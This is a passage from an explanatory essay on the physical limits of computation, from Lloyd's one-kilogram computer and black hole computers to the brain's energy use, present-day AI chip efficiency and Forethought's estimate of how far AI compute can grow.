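for each change. With two states this is h/4E again, but for a long sequence it approaches h/2E, which is half the speed and only twice Bremermann's figure. Lloyd uses the higher number because he treats a computer as a large collection of logic gates, each flipping between two states.

The bound applies to the total number of operations per second, however the designer divides the energy among gates. Spreading the same energy over twice as many gates makes each gate half as fast. An extra joule adds at most about 3 × 10^33 operations per second to a long computation.

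These operations are very small, and a FLOP takes many of them. Even if checking each combination took only one operation, a kilogram running at 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second could check every combination of at most 168 yes-or-no uncertainties in a second. The café owner's hundred would take far less than a second, but 200 would take about 94 years.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied these limits to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, which he called the "ultimate laptop". Its maximum speed is the 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second just derived. A system with W distinguishable states can store log₂ W bits, so its memory is largest when its entropy is largest.

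An exact calculation of the maximum memory would require a complete theory of elementary particles and gravity. Lloyd estimated it by imagining that all the mass has turned into light in a one-litre box. Light with 9 × 10^16 joules of energy in that volume has a temperature of about 590 million kelvin when its entropy is greatest. The entropy is 4E/3T, or 2 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, and dividing by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Including other kinds of particle would change this very little, since even ten thousand times as many kinds would only multiply the memory by ten.

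(The temperature describes the memory when its contents are completely random. During a computation the contents are fully determined, and their entropy is zero.)

Each bit could flip about 2.5 × 10^19 times a second, which is the speed divided by the memory. To use all this memory, though, the computer would have to convert all its matter into energy and still control every part of it. Lloyd compares a typical state of such a memory to a thermonuclear explosion.

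Errors would be an even bigger problem. The computer has to get rid of the random information they create, and Lloyd supposes that it does so by radiating from its surface at its own temperature. The surface of a one-litre cube could then carry away about 7 × 10^40 bits per second, or roughly one bit for every 10^10 operations. The cube would give off 4 × 10^26 watts, about as much as the Sun, and would have to take in the same amount, replacing the energy equivalent of its entire mass in less than a nanosecond.

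Lloyd concluded that the error rate would have to be below one in 10^10. The true limit is stricter, because each rare error produces many bits of randomness, almost 40 at these rates. The computer could therefore tolerate only about three errors in a trillion operations. A real machine would have to run far below the maximum speed.

A more realistic estimate assumes ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, and experimenters have already stored bits on single nuclei. The electrical forces between nuclei and electrons would allow about 10^15 operations per bit per second, for a total of 10^40 operations per second. Sandberg also reaches a limit of 10^15 operations per second for each part of a molecular computer. Changing state that fast takes roughly as much energy as a chemical bond contains, so anything faster would start to break the machine apart.

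Getting data in and out would also be slow. Reading 10^23 bits one after another at a trillion bits per second would take more than 3,000 years.

Lloyd points out that quantum bits made from nuclear spins already reach the speed limit, flipping as fast as the energy of the interaction driving them permits. They are still slow in absolute terms because that energy is a tiny fraction of the energy in their mass.

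### The Bekenstein bound and black holes

Jacob Bekenstein found a more general limit on memory by thinking about black holes. A black hole has an entropy proportional to its surface area. When an object falls in, its own entropy disappears from view, and the hole's area grows by an amount that depends on the object's energy and size. If an object of given energy and size could hold unlimited entropy, dropping it into a black hole could reduce the total, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Bekenstein therefore conjectured that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

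4π²RE/(hc ln 2) bits.

For a mass M within a radius R, the Bekenstein bound is 2.6 × 10^43 × M × R bits, with M in kilograms and R in metres. Bekenstein and Schiffer report that later arguments from quantum theory support the bound without relying on gravity.

The Bekenstein bound limits a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, which has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, to 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Lloyd's estimate of 2.1 × 10^31 bits is about 75 billion times lower because he calculated the storage capacity of hot light, whereas the bound must hold for any contents. Sandberg considers Lloyd's formula a much tighter limit in practice. The Bekenstein bound is not always so high, and for a single proton it is only 44 bits.

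A smaller computer has less memory, but signals cross it sooner. The extreme case is a computer that collapses into a black hole. For one kilogram, this happens at a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, about a trillionth of the size of a proton. Its memory is then 3.8 × 10^16 bits, the maximum the Bekenstein bound allows. That is about five petabytes, which a present-day data centre easily exceeds.

| One kilogram of matter | Memory (bits) | Operations per second | Flips per bit per second |
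|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10^25 | 10^40 | 10^15 |
| Light in a one-litre box | 2 × 10^31 | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| Black hole | 4 × 10^16 | 5.4 × 10^50 | 1.4 × 10^34 |

Collapse into a black hole leaves the matter's total speed unchanged, because its energy is the same, but divides that speed among far fewer bits. Each bit flips in about the time a signal takes to travel around the hole, so every bit can influence every other bit from one step to the next. Such a computer would suit a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last.

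Black holes lose mass by giving off Hawking radiation, and small ones lose it fastest. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black hole computer would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after at most about 10^32 operations. The user would have to encode the problem in the matter that forms the hole and recover the answer from the radiation. This could work only if the radiation preserves information about what fell in, which physicists suspected in 2000 but had not established.

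### Why a bigger machine is not simply a faster one

Under the Margolus-Levitin bound, doubling the amount of matter doubles its maximum computing speed. Whether a larger machine can use that speed depends on how quickly its parts can communicate and how quickly it can remove heat.

Light takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross Lloyd's one-litre computer, long enough for each bit to flip nearly 10^10 times. Most of the work would therefore have to be separate calculations that seldom need results from the other side of the computer. W. W. Bledsoe, a computer scientist who heard of Bremermann's conjecture in 1960, derived a related limit for machines that work one step at a time. Such a machine, if made of matter no denser than any on Earth, can't read its memory more than about 10^20 times a second, however large it is. This is because in less than about 10^-20 seconds, light can't reach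 enough matter to supply two bits at Bremermann's rate.

Sandberg compares systems by dividing the time a signal needs to cross them by the time they take for one step. The ratio is about 1 for a human brain, with signals travelling ten centimetres at 100 metres per second and steps lasting a thousandth of a second. It was between 0.001 and 0.01 for a microprocessor in 1999. When the ratio is large, distant parts must work independently and coordinate only occasionally. Sandberg argues that they could still form one mind, since specialized parts of the human brain also handle quick reactions, with slower coordination between them. But a mind that had to respond as a whole within a tenth of a second, roughly as people do, could be no more than 30,000 kilometres across.

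Heat is often the tighter limit. A sphere of radius r that produces P watts in every cubic metre generates (4/3)πr³P watts in total. Its surface can radiate at most 4πr²σT⁴, where T is the surface temperature and σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10^-8 in standard units. Setting the two equal gives the largest possible radius:

r = 3σT⁴/P.

At 1,000 K, a machine that gives off one watt of heat per litre can be at most 170 metres in radius. Fast erasure can generate far more heat per litre. Sandberg considers a molecular memory with 10^12 bits per cubic centimetre that erases each bit 10^15 times a second. Even at Landauer's limit, every cubic centimetre would give off almost three megawatts, and the material would vaporize.

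One of Sandberg's designs for a very large computer, which he named Zeus, is a diamond-like sphere 9,000 kilometres in radius, with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. A diamond sphere much larger than that would be crushed by its own gravity. The processors occupy an outer layer little more than a kilometre thick, and communication lines fill almost all of the interior. Sandberg estimates that Zeus could perform up to 10^49 operations per second, counting each step of a processor as one operation. But at a working temperature of 4 K it could radiate only 10^10 watts, enough to erase about 3 × 10^32 bits per second. At full speed, Zeus would therefore have to be almost perfectly reversible, with fewer than one operation in 10^16 erasing a bit.

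Spreading the machine out makes cooling much easier. Sandberg also describes a swarm of machines orbiting a star at the Earth's distance from the Sun. The swarm could erase around 10^46 bits per second, but messages between distant parts would take 11 minutes on average.

Hannah Earley's doctoral thesis, *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021), analyses how much reversible computing helps when heat has to escape through a surface. It contrasts the quantum speed limit, which grows with a computer's volume, with the limit on heat flow, which grows with its surface area. The heat-flow limit applies to any surface that encloses the machine. Radiators that stick out into space help, as Sandberg notes, but they also enlarge the enclosing surface.

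A reversible computer can partly escape this limit by running slowly. Suppose a region of volume V and surface area A contains N processors, with N proportional to V, and each takes f steps per second. The energy wasted per step is proportional to f, as with the bead in water and the gradually charged circuit, so the total heat produced per second is proportional to Nf². The surface can remove heat at a rate proportional to A. The maximum speed of each processor is therefore proportional to √(A/V), and the maximum total number of steps per second is proportional to √(AV). Earley derives this scaling in *Engines of Parsimony* (2020).

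Making a machine's radius ten times larger raises its quantum limit by a factor of 1,000. A computer that erases bits at every step can do only 100 times as much work, because its surface is 100 times larger. A reversible computer can do about 316 times as much, though each of its processors must run about three times slower.

Gravity also limits growth, because a sphere of radius *l* becomes a black hole if its mass exceeds *l*c²/2G, where G is the gravitational constant. The largest mass it can contain is therefore proportional to its radius, not its volume. Ng (2008), in *Spacetime foam*, combines this limit with the Margolus-Levitin bound. Together they imply that the maximum number of operations the sphere can perform in the time light takes to cross it is proportional to *l*², and so to its surface area. For a radius of one metre, the maximum is about 2 × 10^69 operations in seven nanoseconds,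 but the sphere would have to contain about a hundred times the mass of the Earth.

### Can energy limit the number of logical steps?

All these speed estimates assume that each logical step puts the computer into a state fully distinguishable from the last one, as it does in an ordinary computer. A quantum computer can take steps that change its state only slightly, and the Margolus-Levitin theorem doesn't set a minimum time for those.

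Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a machine that exploits this. It uses one set of quantum bits for the calculation and another as a clock that counts the steps. Unlike an ordinary computer, which has completed a definite number of steps at any moment, the machine is in a combination of many stages at once, with each clock reading tied to the matching stage of the calculation. The combination moves along the sequence of steps like a broad wave.

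If the calculation has G steps and the wave is about G steps wide, moving the wave forward by one step hardly changes the state. The wave has to move by its whole width before the new state is fully distinguishable from the old one. Jordan adds idle steps before and after the calculation, so that the wave starts entirely before the first real step and ends almost entirely after the last. On the way it passes through about three distinguishable states, whether G is a thousand or a billion. In one worked example, the finished answer is available at the end with a probability of at least 88%. The timing of each step is very uncertain, but the steps can't get out of order because every stage has its own clock reading.

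The ratio of computing speed to energy in this design grows in proportion to G, without limit. This refutes the claim that energy alone caps the number of logical steps per second, but it does not show that a machine can be arbitrarily fast. If the forces between the quantum bits have a fixed strength, a longer calculation needs less energy but does not run faster. Running faster at constant energy would require forces that grow in proportion to G or even G². Jordan leaves open whether another design could avoid this requirement and whether such a machine could cope with noise.

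It would also need a lot of memory. The simplest clock uses one quantum bit per step, so a trillion steps would take more than a trillion quantum bits. A more compact clock needs only a few million, but each interaction must then involve six quantum bits at once instead of four.

*Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) gives a smaller example. A computer receives a long string of zeros and ones and must name a number, either 0 or n, that is not the remainder when the number of ones is divided by 2n. If n = 2 and the string has eight ones, the remainder after dividing by 4 is 0, so the only correct answer is 2. If the string has nine ones, the remainder is 1, so either answer is correct.

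A conventional computer would store the count in bits and flip at least one of them whenever a 1 arrives. Sinitsyn instead uses a single quantum bit, which can point in any direction, and turns it by 1/n of a half-turn each time a 1 arrives. The intermediate directions are too close together for a measurement to distinguish reliably, but counts of 0 and n correspond to opposite directions, so a single measurement at the end can always rule out one of those two counts. Each step turns the quantum bit 1/n as far as a full flip would, so with control forces of the same strength it can take 1/n of the time.

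The method works because answering the question requires so little information. Measuring the quantum bit would not reveal the remainder itself. Small errors in the angle accumulate, so a longer string requires more precise control. Sinitsyn considers his example cleaner than Jordan's, which simulates a series of logic gates instead of solving a stated problem and may not allow efficient error correction.

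Neither example contradicts the Margolus-Levitin theorem. The theorem still limits how many distinguishable states a system can pass through, so it limits any computer that could reliably read out the result of each step, as every conventional computer could. But the examples show that a limit on distinguishable states does not, in general, limit the number of logical steps. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) accepts Jordan's conclusion that a realistic limit needs further assumptions about how densely a computer can store information and how fast signals travel.

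Jordan shows how those assumptions restore a limit. Two quantum bits can't interact faster than a signal can pass between them, so closer packing allows faster steps. In a litre of matter with 10^25 bits, neighbours are about 5 × 10^-10 metres apart, and light takes 1.5 × 10^-18 seconds to cross that distance. An operation is now one interaction between two neighbouring bits, so the limit is a few times 10^42 operations per second. This is a few hundred times Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter.

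The same calculation for the 2 × 10^31 bits of Lloyd's light-filled box gives about 10^51 operations per second, within a factor of two of the Margolus-Levitin figure. So 10^50 to 10^51 operations per second per kilogram is still a reasonable upper limit at that density, even though energy alone does not impose it. The argument becomes doubtful at much higher densities. Jordan warns that when quantum gravity matters, it may no longer be clear what it means for two bits to be neighbours.

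### What errors add to the limits

Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, add a limit that depends on mistakes. Even a reversible computer has to store or erase its records of errors. If each step goes wrong with a small probability ε, a computation of t steps uses up about

t × ε × log₂(1/ε)

blank bits. The memory needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, even for a program that would need very little memory on a perfect machine. This doesn't depend on whether successive states are distinguishable, so it also limits designs like Jordan's if each logical step has some chance of error. With one error in 10^10 operations, Lloyd's one-litre computer would fill its entire memory with records of errors in about 10^-11 seconds unless it could expel them.

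Reilly and Lloyd calculate that half of a black hole's energy is available for computing and the other half is heat. The number of operations a black hole can perform in its lifetime grows as the fourth power of its mass, but its memory grows only as the square. Errors would overwhelm the memory of a one-kilogram black hole if it made more than about one error in 10^15 operations. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the limit is about one in 10^76.

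Getting the answer out may be just as hard. The radiation looks completely random until the hole has reached half its lifetime, which takes about 10^67 years for a hole as heavy as the Sun. The user would then have to collect all the radiation emitted so far and unscramble it, and several theorists suspect that unscrambling it would take an impractically long computation. Reilly and Lloyd find it hard to imagine, even in principle, how anyone could program a black hole or read its output.

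## How far brains and present-day chips are from the limits

Lloyd estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform 10^40 operations per second. A human brain weighs a little more than a kilogram but performs far fewer, as does any chip. Energy supply or heat removal limits both long before they reach the speed limits of quantum mechanics, so Landauer's limit is a more useful benchmark for them.

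### Twenty watts at Landauer's limit

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses 20% of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). For an adult, this is about 20 watts. Erasing a bit releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature (310 K), so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain* (2020), by Joseph Carlsmith, uses this figure to estimate an upper bound on the FLOP per second that a computer would need to do everything a brain does. The bound depends on how many bits a FLOP erases. If each FLOP erases one bit, 20 watts is enough for 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. But an 8-bit FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least 8 bits, which lowers the bound to about 10^21. Existing digital circuits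 also erase intermediate results. The most efficient ones erase about 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits when n is 8, which lowers the bound to about 10^19.

As Carlsmith acknowledges, none of these is a strict bound, because the brain may not be doing anything like FLOP, and a reversible computation can run for a long time while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith compares the problem to using the amount of mortar in an old bridge to estimate how many bricks a new one needs, which works only if the old bridge is made of bricks.

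The bound therefore also assumes that the smallest useful operation in the brain releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, and that one FLOP is enough to replace it. The evidence for the first assumption is good. A molecule of ATP, which carries energy inside cells, releases about 25 kT, and a spike, the electrical pulse that a neuron sends, dissipates 10^10 to 10^11 kT in the cortex. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do work equivalent to a FLOP, which would put the bound below 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

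That argument hardly uses Landauer's principle, since it starts from the cell's actual machinery. The second premise is based mostly on the judgement of the experts Carlsmith interviewed. He gives a probability of under 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP per second.

### What the brain gets for its energy

Carlsmith's central estimates are far below the bound. He considers 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible, based on the computation needed to model the signalling of neurons and synapses well enough to reproduce what the brain does. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough.

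Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation from an artificial system. A program that classifies images ten times a second needs about 10^10 FLOP per second. If matching human performance would take 100 times as much, and the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or between 0.01% and 0.1% of the whole brain, then the whole brain comes to between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP per second. He calls the inputs "very made-up", so the agreement is only weak support.

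If a 20-watt brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, so each FLOP takes 2 × 10^-14 joules. That is about seven million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. The plausible range is 70,000 to 700 million times that minimum.

Changing the unit of work can move the answer much further, as Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* shows. A detailed model of the electric currents in a neuron takes about 1.2 million FLOP to simulate one small compartment for a second. If each of the brain's roughly 8 × 10^14 synapses needed that much, the whole brain would do the equivalent of about 10^21 FLOP per second. Its 20 watts would then be enough to erase only about seven bits per FLOP, which would put it almost at Landauer's limit. A simpler model of a neuron needs about a hundredth as many FLOP. At the other extreme, a theoretical study of one kind of model network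 found that each spike loses about one bit of information. At 10^11 spikes per second, the minimum power is 3 × 10^-10 watts, so the brain's power use is 11 orders of magnitude above the limit.

The detailed model is the least convincing basis for a comparison, because simulating a system can take far more computation than the system itself performs. Accurately simulating a single transistor, for example, takes many FLOP.

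Measurements of energy use avoid part of this problem. Work on blowflies, summarized in *Brain activity and cognition*, was the first to quantify the energy needed to process sensory information. By Carlsmith's account, the synapses and cells used 10^5 to 10^8 kT per bit. For the human cortex, Levy and Calvert's *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020) separated the energy spent on computation from the energy spent on sending signals. It put computation at 0.2 watts and long-distance communication at more than 20 times as much. Their revised version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (2021), gave 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication, a ratio of 35. The computation estimate halved between versions, so it is accurate to within a factor of two at best, but communication uses far more energy than computation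 in both. Levy and Calvert also found that computation alone yields about 10^8 times fewer bits per joule than the physical ideal.

Ma and Guo recently reached a very different estimate by simulating groups of neurons whose collective electrical rhythms carry information. According to Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency*, they concluded that the brain uses only 1.26 times Landauer's limit and performs up to 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP per second. But at that rate, a 20-watt brain would use about 1,100 times the limit per FLOP. Both figures can be right only if each FLOP counts as many hundreds of erasures or if most of the brain's power is left out. The result also comes from a theory of how the brain might store information, whereas the blowfly figures come from real cells.

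### Cannell's case that the brain is nearly as good as it gets

In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for a machine of its size. He disputes a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that the gap is about a factor of a million.

Cannell's main point is that a brain consists mostly of wiring, and that sending signals along wires also takes energy. Landauer's limit at room temperature is 0.018 electronvolts (eV), but a signal that weak would be lost in the noise, so Cannell allows 0.1 eV for an unreliable signal and 1 eV for a reliable one. He then treats a wire as a chain of tiles, each about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron at that energy, and assumes that moving a bit across each tile takes the full amount of energy. Moving one bit one millimetre then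 takes about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) for a reliable signal, close to what real wires use.

The brain has around a million kilometres of nerve fibre. At ten bits per second, Cannell's formula gives about one watt for reliable signals and a tenth of that for unreliable ones. Estimates of the power the brain actually uses for signalling are within about a factor of ten of this.

He makes a separate estimate for synapses, which he compares to analogue multipliers. An analogue device represents a number by an amount of charge, so random variation in the number of charged particles limits its precision. It needs about 100,000 particles for 8-bit precision. At 0.1 eV per particle, the brain's synapses together need 0.1 to 1 watt, again not far below the real figure.

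Cannell infers from this that machines built from ordinary hardware can't think much better per watt than people do. They could think faster, but only by using more power. An artificial brain that used 10 watts at the brain's top rate of about 1,000 steps per second would need 10 kilowatts at a million steps per second and 10 megawatts at a billion.

### The replies to Cannell

The main reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, argues that the thermodynamic analysis is flawed. The analysis is weakest in its treatment of wires. Moving a bit does not erase it, so thermodynamics does not require a signal to dissipate more energy with every nanometre it travels.

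Cannell's formula agrees with real wires for a more ordinary reason, the energy needed to charge them. Changing a wire's voltage takes about CV² of energy, where C is its capacitance. On a chip C is about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre, so a one-volt signal uses about 200 femtojoules per millimetre. The energy falls with the square of the voltage, so at 0.1 volts it is 2 femtojoules per millimetre, a fifth of what Cannell's formula gives. A circuit that charges its wires gradually can recover most of that. The energy lost in a wire depends on its capacitance, its voltage and how fast it is charged, all of which engineers can change to some extent.

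Machines could also save energy by sending signals as light. Cannell agrees that optical signals are vastly more efficient over long distances, but he rejects them because light has a wavelength about 1,000 times that of the electrons, which makes optical parts too bulky for the short connections that fill a chip. He also considers superconducting wires impractical for the foreseeable future. His objection to light is fair for short connections, but Levy and Calvert found that long-distance communication, where Cannell agrees light is more efficient, uses most of the cortex's signalling energy. How much a machine would save by using light depends on the energy needed to convert electrical signals into light and back.

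The synapse estimate depends heavily on precision, because each extra bit requires roughly four times as many charged particles. Cannell cites measurements that put the average synapse at around 5 bits, which would require about 1,000 particles instead of 100,000. He argues that the most precise synapses dominate the total, which may be true, but he has no measurement of how many of those synapses there are.

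Critics also attacked his treatment of heat, and *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* lists convection versus radiation among the disputed points. Cannell calculated that a brain a tenth as wide with the same power would reach about 1,180 K if it could lose heat only by radiation. Real brains are cooled by blood, which Sandberg says flows at 750 to 1,000 millilitres per minute. That much blood can carry away 20 watts by warming about 0.3 to 0.4 °C. A smaller brain would be harder to cool, but we can't use the radiation formula to calculate how much harder. Cannell replied that this part was not central to his case.

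His premise about the importance of communication has held up well. Levy and Calvert's audit agrees with it, and it applies even more strongly to computers. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules on a modern chip, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much. He is also right that a reliable signal needs more than kT ln 2 of energy if the machine dissipates that energy each time.

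A machine laid out like a brain, with signals that run along ordinary wires and lose their energy on the way, may have little room to become more energy-efficient. That does not limit how much thinking a watt can support in general, because another machine could use shorter connections, lower voltages, light, or an algorithm that moves less data.

### What chips could do in 2026

The chipmaker NVIDIA specifies its newest system, Vera Rubin, for a whole data centre. A 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 Rubin processors and performs up to 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP per second with 4-bit numbers, 7 × 10^20 with 8-bit numbers and 1.6 × 10^20 with 16-bit numbers. Dividing by the power gives 1.4 × 10^13, 7 × 10^12 and 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. (NVIDIA also advertises 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second, but that figure assumes that the chip can skip some of the arithmetic because many of the numbers are zero.)

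At 8 bits, each FLOP on a present-day chip uses about 50 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Carlsmith's best guess is that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second. Matching that with chips would take around 140 watts, about seven times the power the brain uses. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^17, it would take 14 kilowatts. The physicist Lawrence Krauss once argued that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, a figure Sandberg criticized at the time.

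Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Cannell puts the brain's storage at around 10^15 bits. A Rubin processor has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing that much would take about 430 processors, which would use 1.1 megawatts. Together they could do the arithmetic of several thousand brains, at 10^15 FLOP per second per brain, so the hardware is much better suited to running many copies of one mind in parallel than to running a single copy.

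Rated speeds are also hard to reach. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes that memory speed often limits how fast chips can run a trained model. Its *AI chips* pages show that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counting FLOP alone therefore understates how quickly the hardware is improving for running agents.

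### The ceiling for ordinary chips

Nearly all processors use CMOS, the standard silicon technology, in which every switch turns its stored energy into heat. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated for Epoch AI how efficient such chips could ever become. They worked with 4-bit numbers and added up two losses:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

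The first term is for transistors, where Q is the heat from one switch and N is the number of switches per FLOP. Q is at least ten times Landauer's limit because a transistor has to hold its state reliably. Ho and colleagues consider values from 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules. A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch each time, so the minimum for N is 30, but control circuits could raise it to 3,000.

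The second term is for wires, with at least one wire charged per switch. C is now the capacitance per metre, L is the average wire length and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues suppose that future wires could have a tenth of today's capacitance at best, lengths of 12.5 to 190 nanometres, and voltages of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They exclude lower voltages because a transistor's on and off states would then be barely distinguishable.

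With values in the middle of each range, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules. Ho and colleagues drew values at random from all the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, with a typical error of a factor of five in either direction. To convert this to other precisions, they assume energy grows with the square of the number of bits.

| Precision | Rubin data centre (FLOP per joule) | Estimated CMOS ceiling | Room for improvement |
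|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1.4 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | about 340 times |
| 8-bit | 7 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | about 170 times |
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | about 180 times |

Ho and colleagues found room for a 207-fold improvement over the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2023. One reason the gap looks no smaller now is that the Rubin figures cover the whole site, including networking, while the H100 figure covers only the chip. If energy efficiency kept improving at the historical rate given in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), chips would reach the ceiling in 15 to 17 years.

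A ceiling on energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips keep getting cheaper while electricity does not, energy will eventually make up most of the cost of computing.

The ceiling allows a better test of Cannell's inference. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, the ceiling at 8-bit precision is about 24 times the brain's efficiency, so even ordinary chips could do considerably more computation per watt than people. If the figure is 10^17, the brain already does four times as much computation per joule as these chips ever will, and Cannell would be right about ordinary hardware. The ceiling does not apply to reversible, analogue or optical computers, or to chips that compute inside their memory.

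### Forethought's estimate of the room left

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) combined hardware and software in one estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits*, which they wrote for the research organization Forethought and call a rough research note. They measure effective compute, the amount of hardware computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the FLOP adds one order of magnitude, as would ten times as many chips.

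| Source of growth | Main assumption | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | Efficiency rises from 10^13 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule | about 6 |
| More chips, powered on Earth | AI gets 100 times its share of electricity, and energy supply grows 3,000-fold | about 5 |
| More chips, powered from space | AI uses the Sun's whole output | another 9 |
| Better software | Training becomes far more efficient than human learning | about 13 |

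The total is 24 orders of magnitude with energy collected on Earth and 33 with all the Sun's energy.

For chips, Davidson and colleagues start from Landauer's limit of about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule and assume 10 erasures per FLOP. An 8-bit operation must lose eight bits, and the other two erasures allow for intermediate steps. But Carlsmith cites 512 erasures for an actual 8-bit multiplier, which would lower the ceiling to about 7 × 10^17 FLOP per joule, 5 orders of magnitude above Rubin instead of 6.6. Reversible computing could bring the number of erasures closer to 10, but the estimate is meant for irreversible chips. Making switches reliable lowers the ceiling by another one or two orders of magnitude if each switch wastes its energy. A safer estimate for irreversible chips is therefore 3 or 4 orders of magnitude of improvement over Rubin, rather than 6, and ordinary CMOS allows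 only a little over 2. Fully reversible machines could exceed all of these limits.

The estimate for production is based on electricity use. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity when Davidson and colleagues wrote, so a hundredfold increase would bring them to between 10% and 30%. Part of that increase has already happened. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, the electrical power those chips need grew about 1.8-fold a year. The 3,000-fold increase in energy supply is much more speculative. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and 3,000 times that is about a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The remaining 9 orders of magnitude need a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun.

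Software contributes the largest and least certain number. Davidson and colleagues take the computation in a human lifetime of learning to be 10^24 FLOP, or 10^15 FLOP per second for about 30 years. They guessed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10^29 FLOP by assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That is 10^5 times the computation a person uses to learn, from which they infer that there are at least 5 orders of magnitude to gain. They add another 4 to 12 because people spend little of their lives studying, much of what they learn from is poor material, and evolution probably did not find the best algorithm. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

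GPT-6 came out in 2026, and the guess now looks too high. A 100-megawatt Rubin site running at full rated speed with 8-bit numbers would take four and a half years to perform 10^29 FLOP, and Rubin was only starting to ship in quantity that year. A more realistic run would use the equivalent of 100 megawatts to a gigawatt of this hardware for three months at 40% of its rated speed, performing between 2 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^28 FLOP. This reduces the gap to human learning to 3 or 4 orders of magnitude, and the whole range for software becomes roughly 7 to 16.

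The correction is small compared with the other uncertainties. Carlsmith's range for the brain would put a lifetime of learning at 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Comparing a model with one person is also awkward, because GPT-6 learned far more languages and subjects than anyone does in a lifetime, and some of its extra training went into learning them. The additional 4 to 12 orders of magnitude are a judgement about how much better than a brain a learning system could be, and no experiment supports the upper end.

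Software gains of this kind also apply to learning, but they don't help with exhaustive search, so the café owner who checks every case can benefit only from hardware gains. She could add about 66 yes-or-no uncertainties to her list if she had the full 20 orders of magnitude more computing power that Forethought attributes to better and more numerous chips, a figure that includes using all the Sun's energy.

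## The most computation a planet, a star or the universe could supply

In Forethought's most generous case, AI can use the Sun's entire energy output. Dividing an energy supply by the energy needed per operation gives an upper limit on the computation it could support. Here an operation means erasing one bit, because Landauer's limit sets the minimum energy for that on any hardware.

The calculation assumes that all the power goes into erasing bits, that each erasure uses exactly the minimum energy, and that the heat leaves at 300 K. Take the sunlight that reaches Earth. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put it at 1,360 watts per square metre and the Earth's surface at 5.1 × 10^14 square metres. The disc that faces the Sun has a quarter of that area, so the power is

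1,360 × 1.28 × 10^14 = 1.7 × 10^17 watts.

Erasing one bit at 300 K takes 2.87 × 10^-21 joules, so the sunlight is enough for

(1.7 × 10^17) / (2.87 × 10^-21) = 6 × 10^37 erasures per second.

| Power supply | Watts | Erasures per second at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| One-gigawatt data centre | 10^9 | 3.5 × 10^29 |
| All the energy humanity used in 2022 | 2 × 10^13 | 7 × 10^33 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 6 × 10^37 |
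| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^47 |
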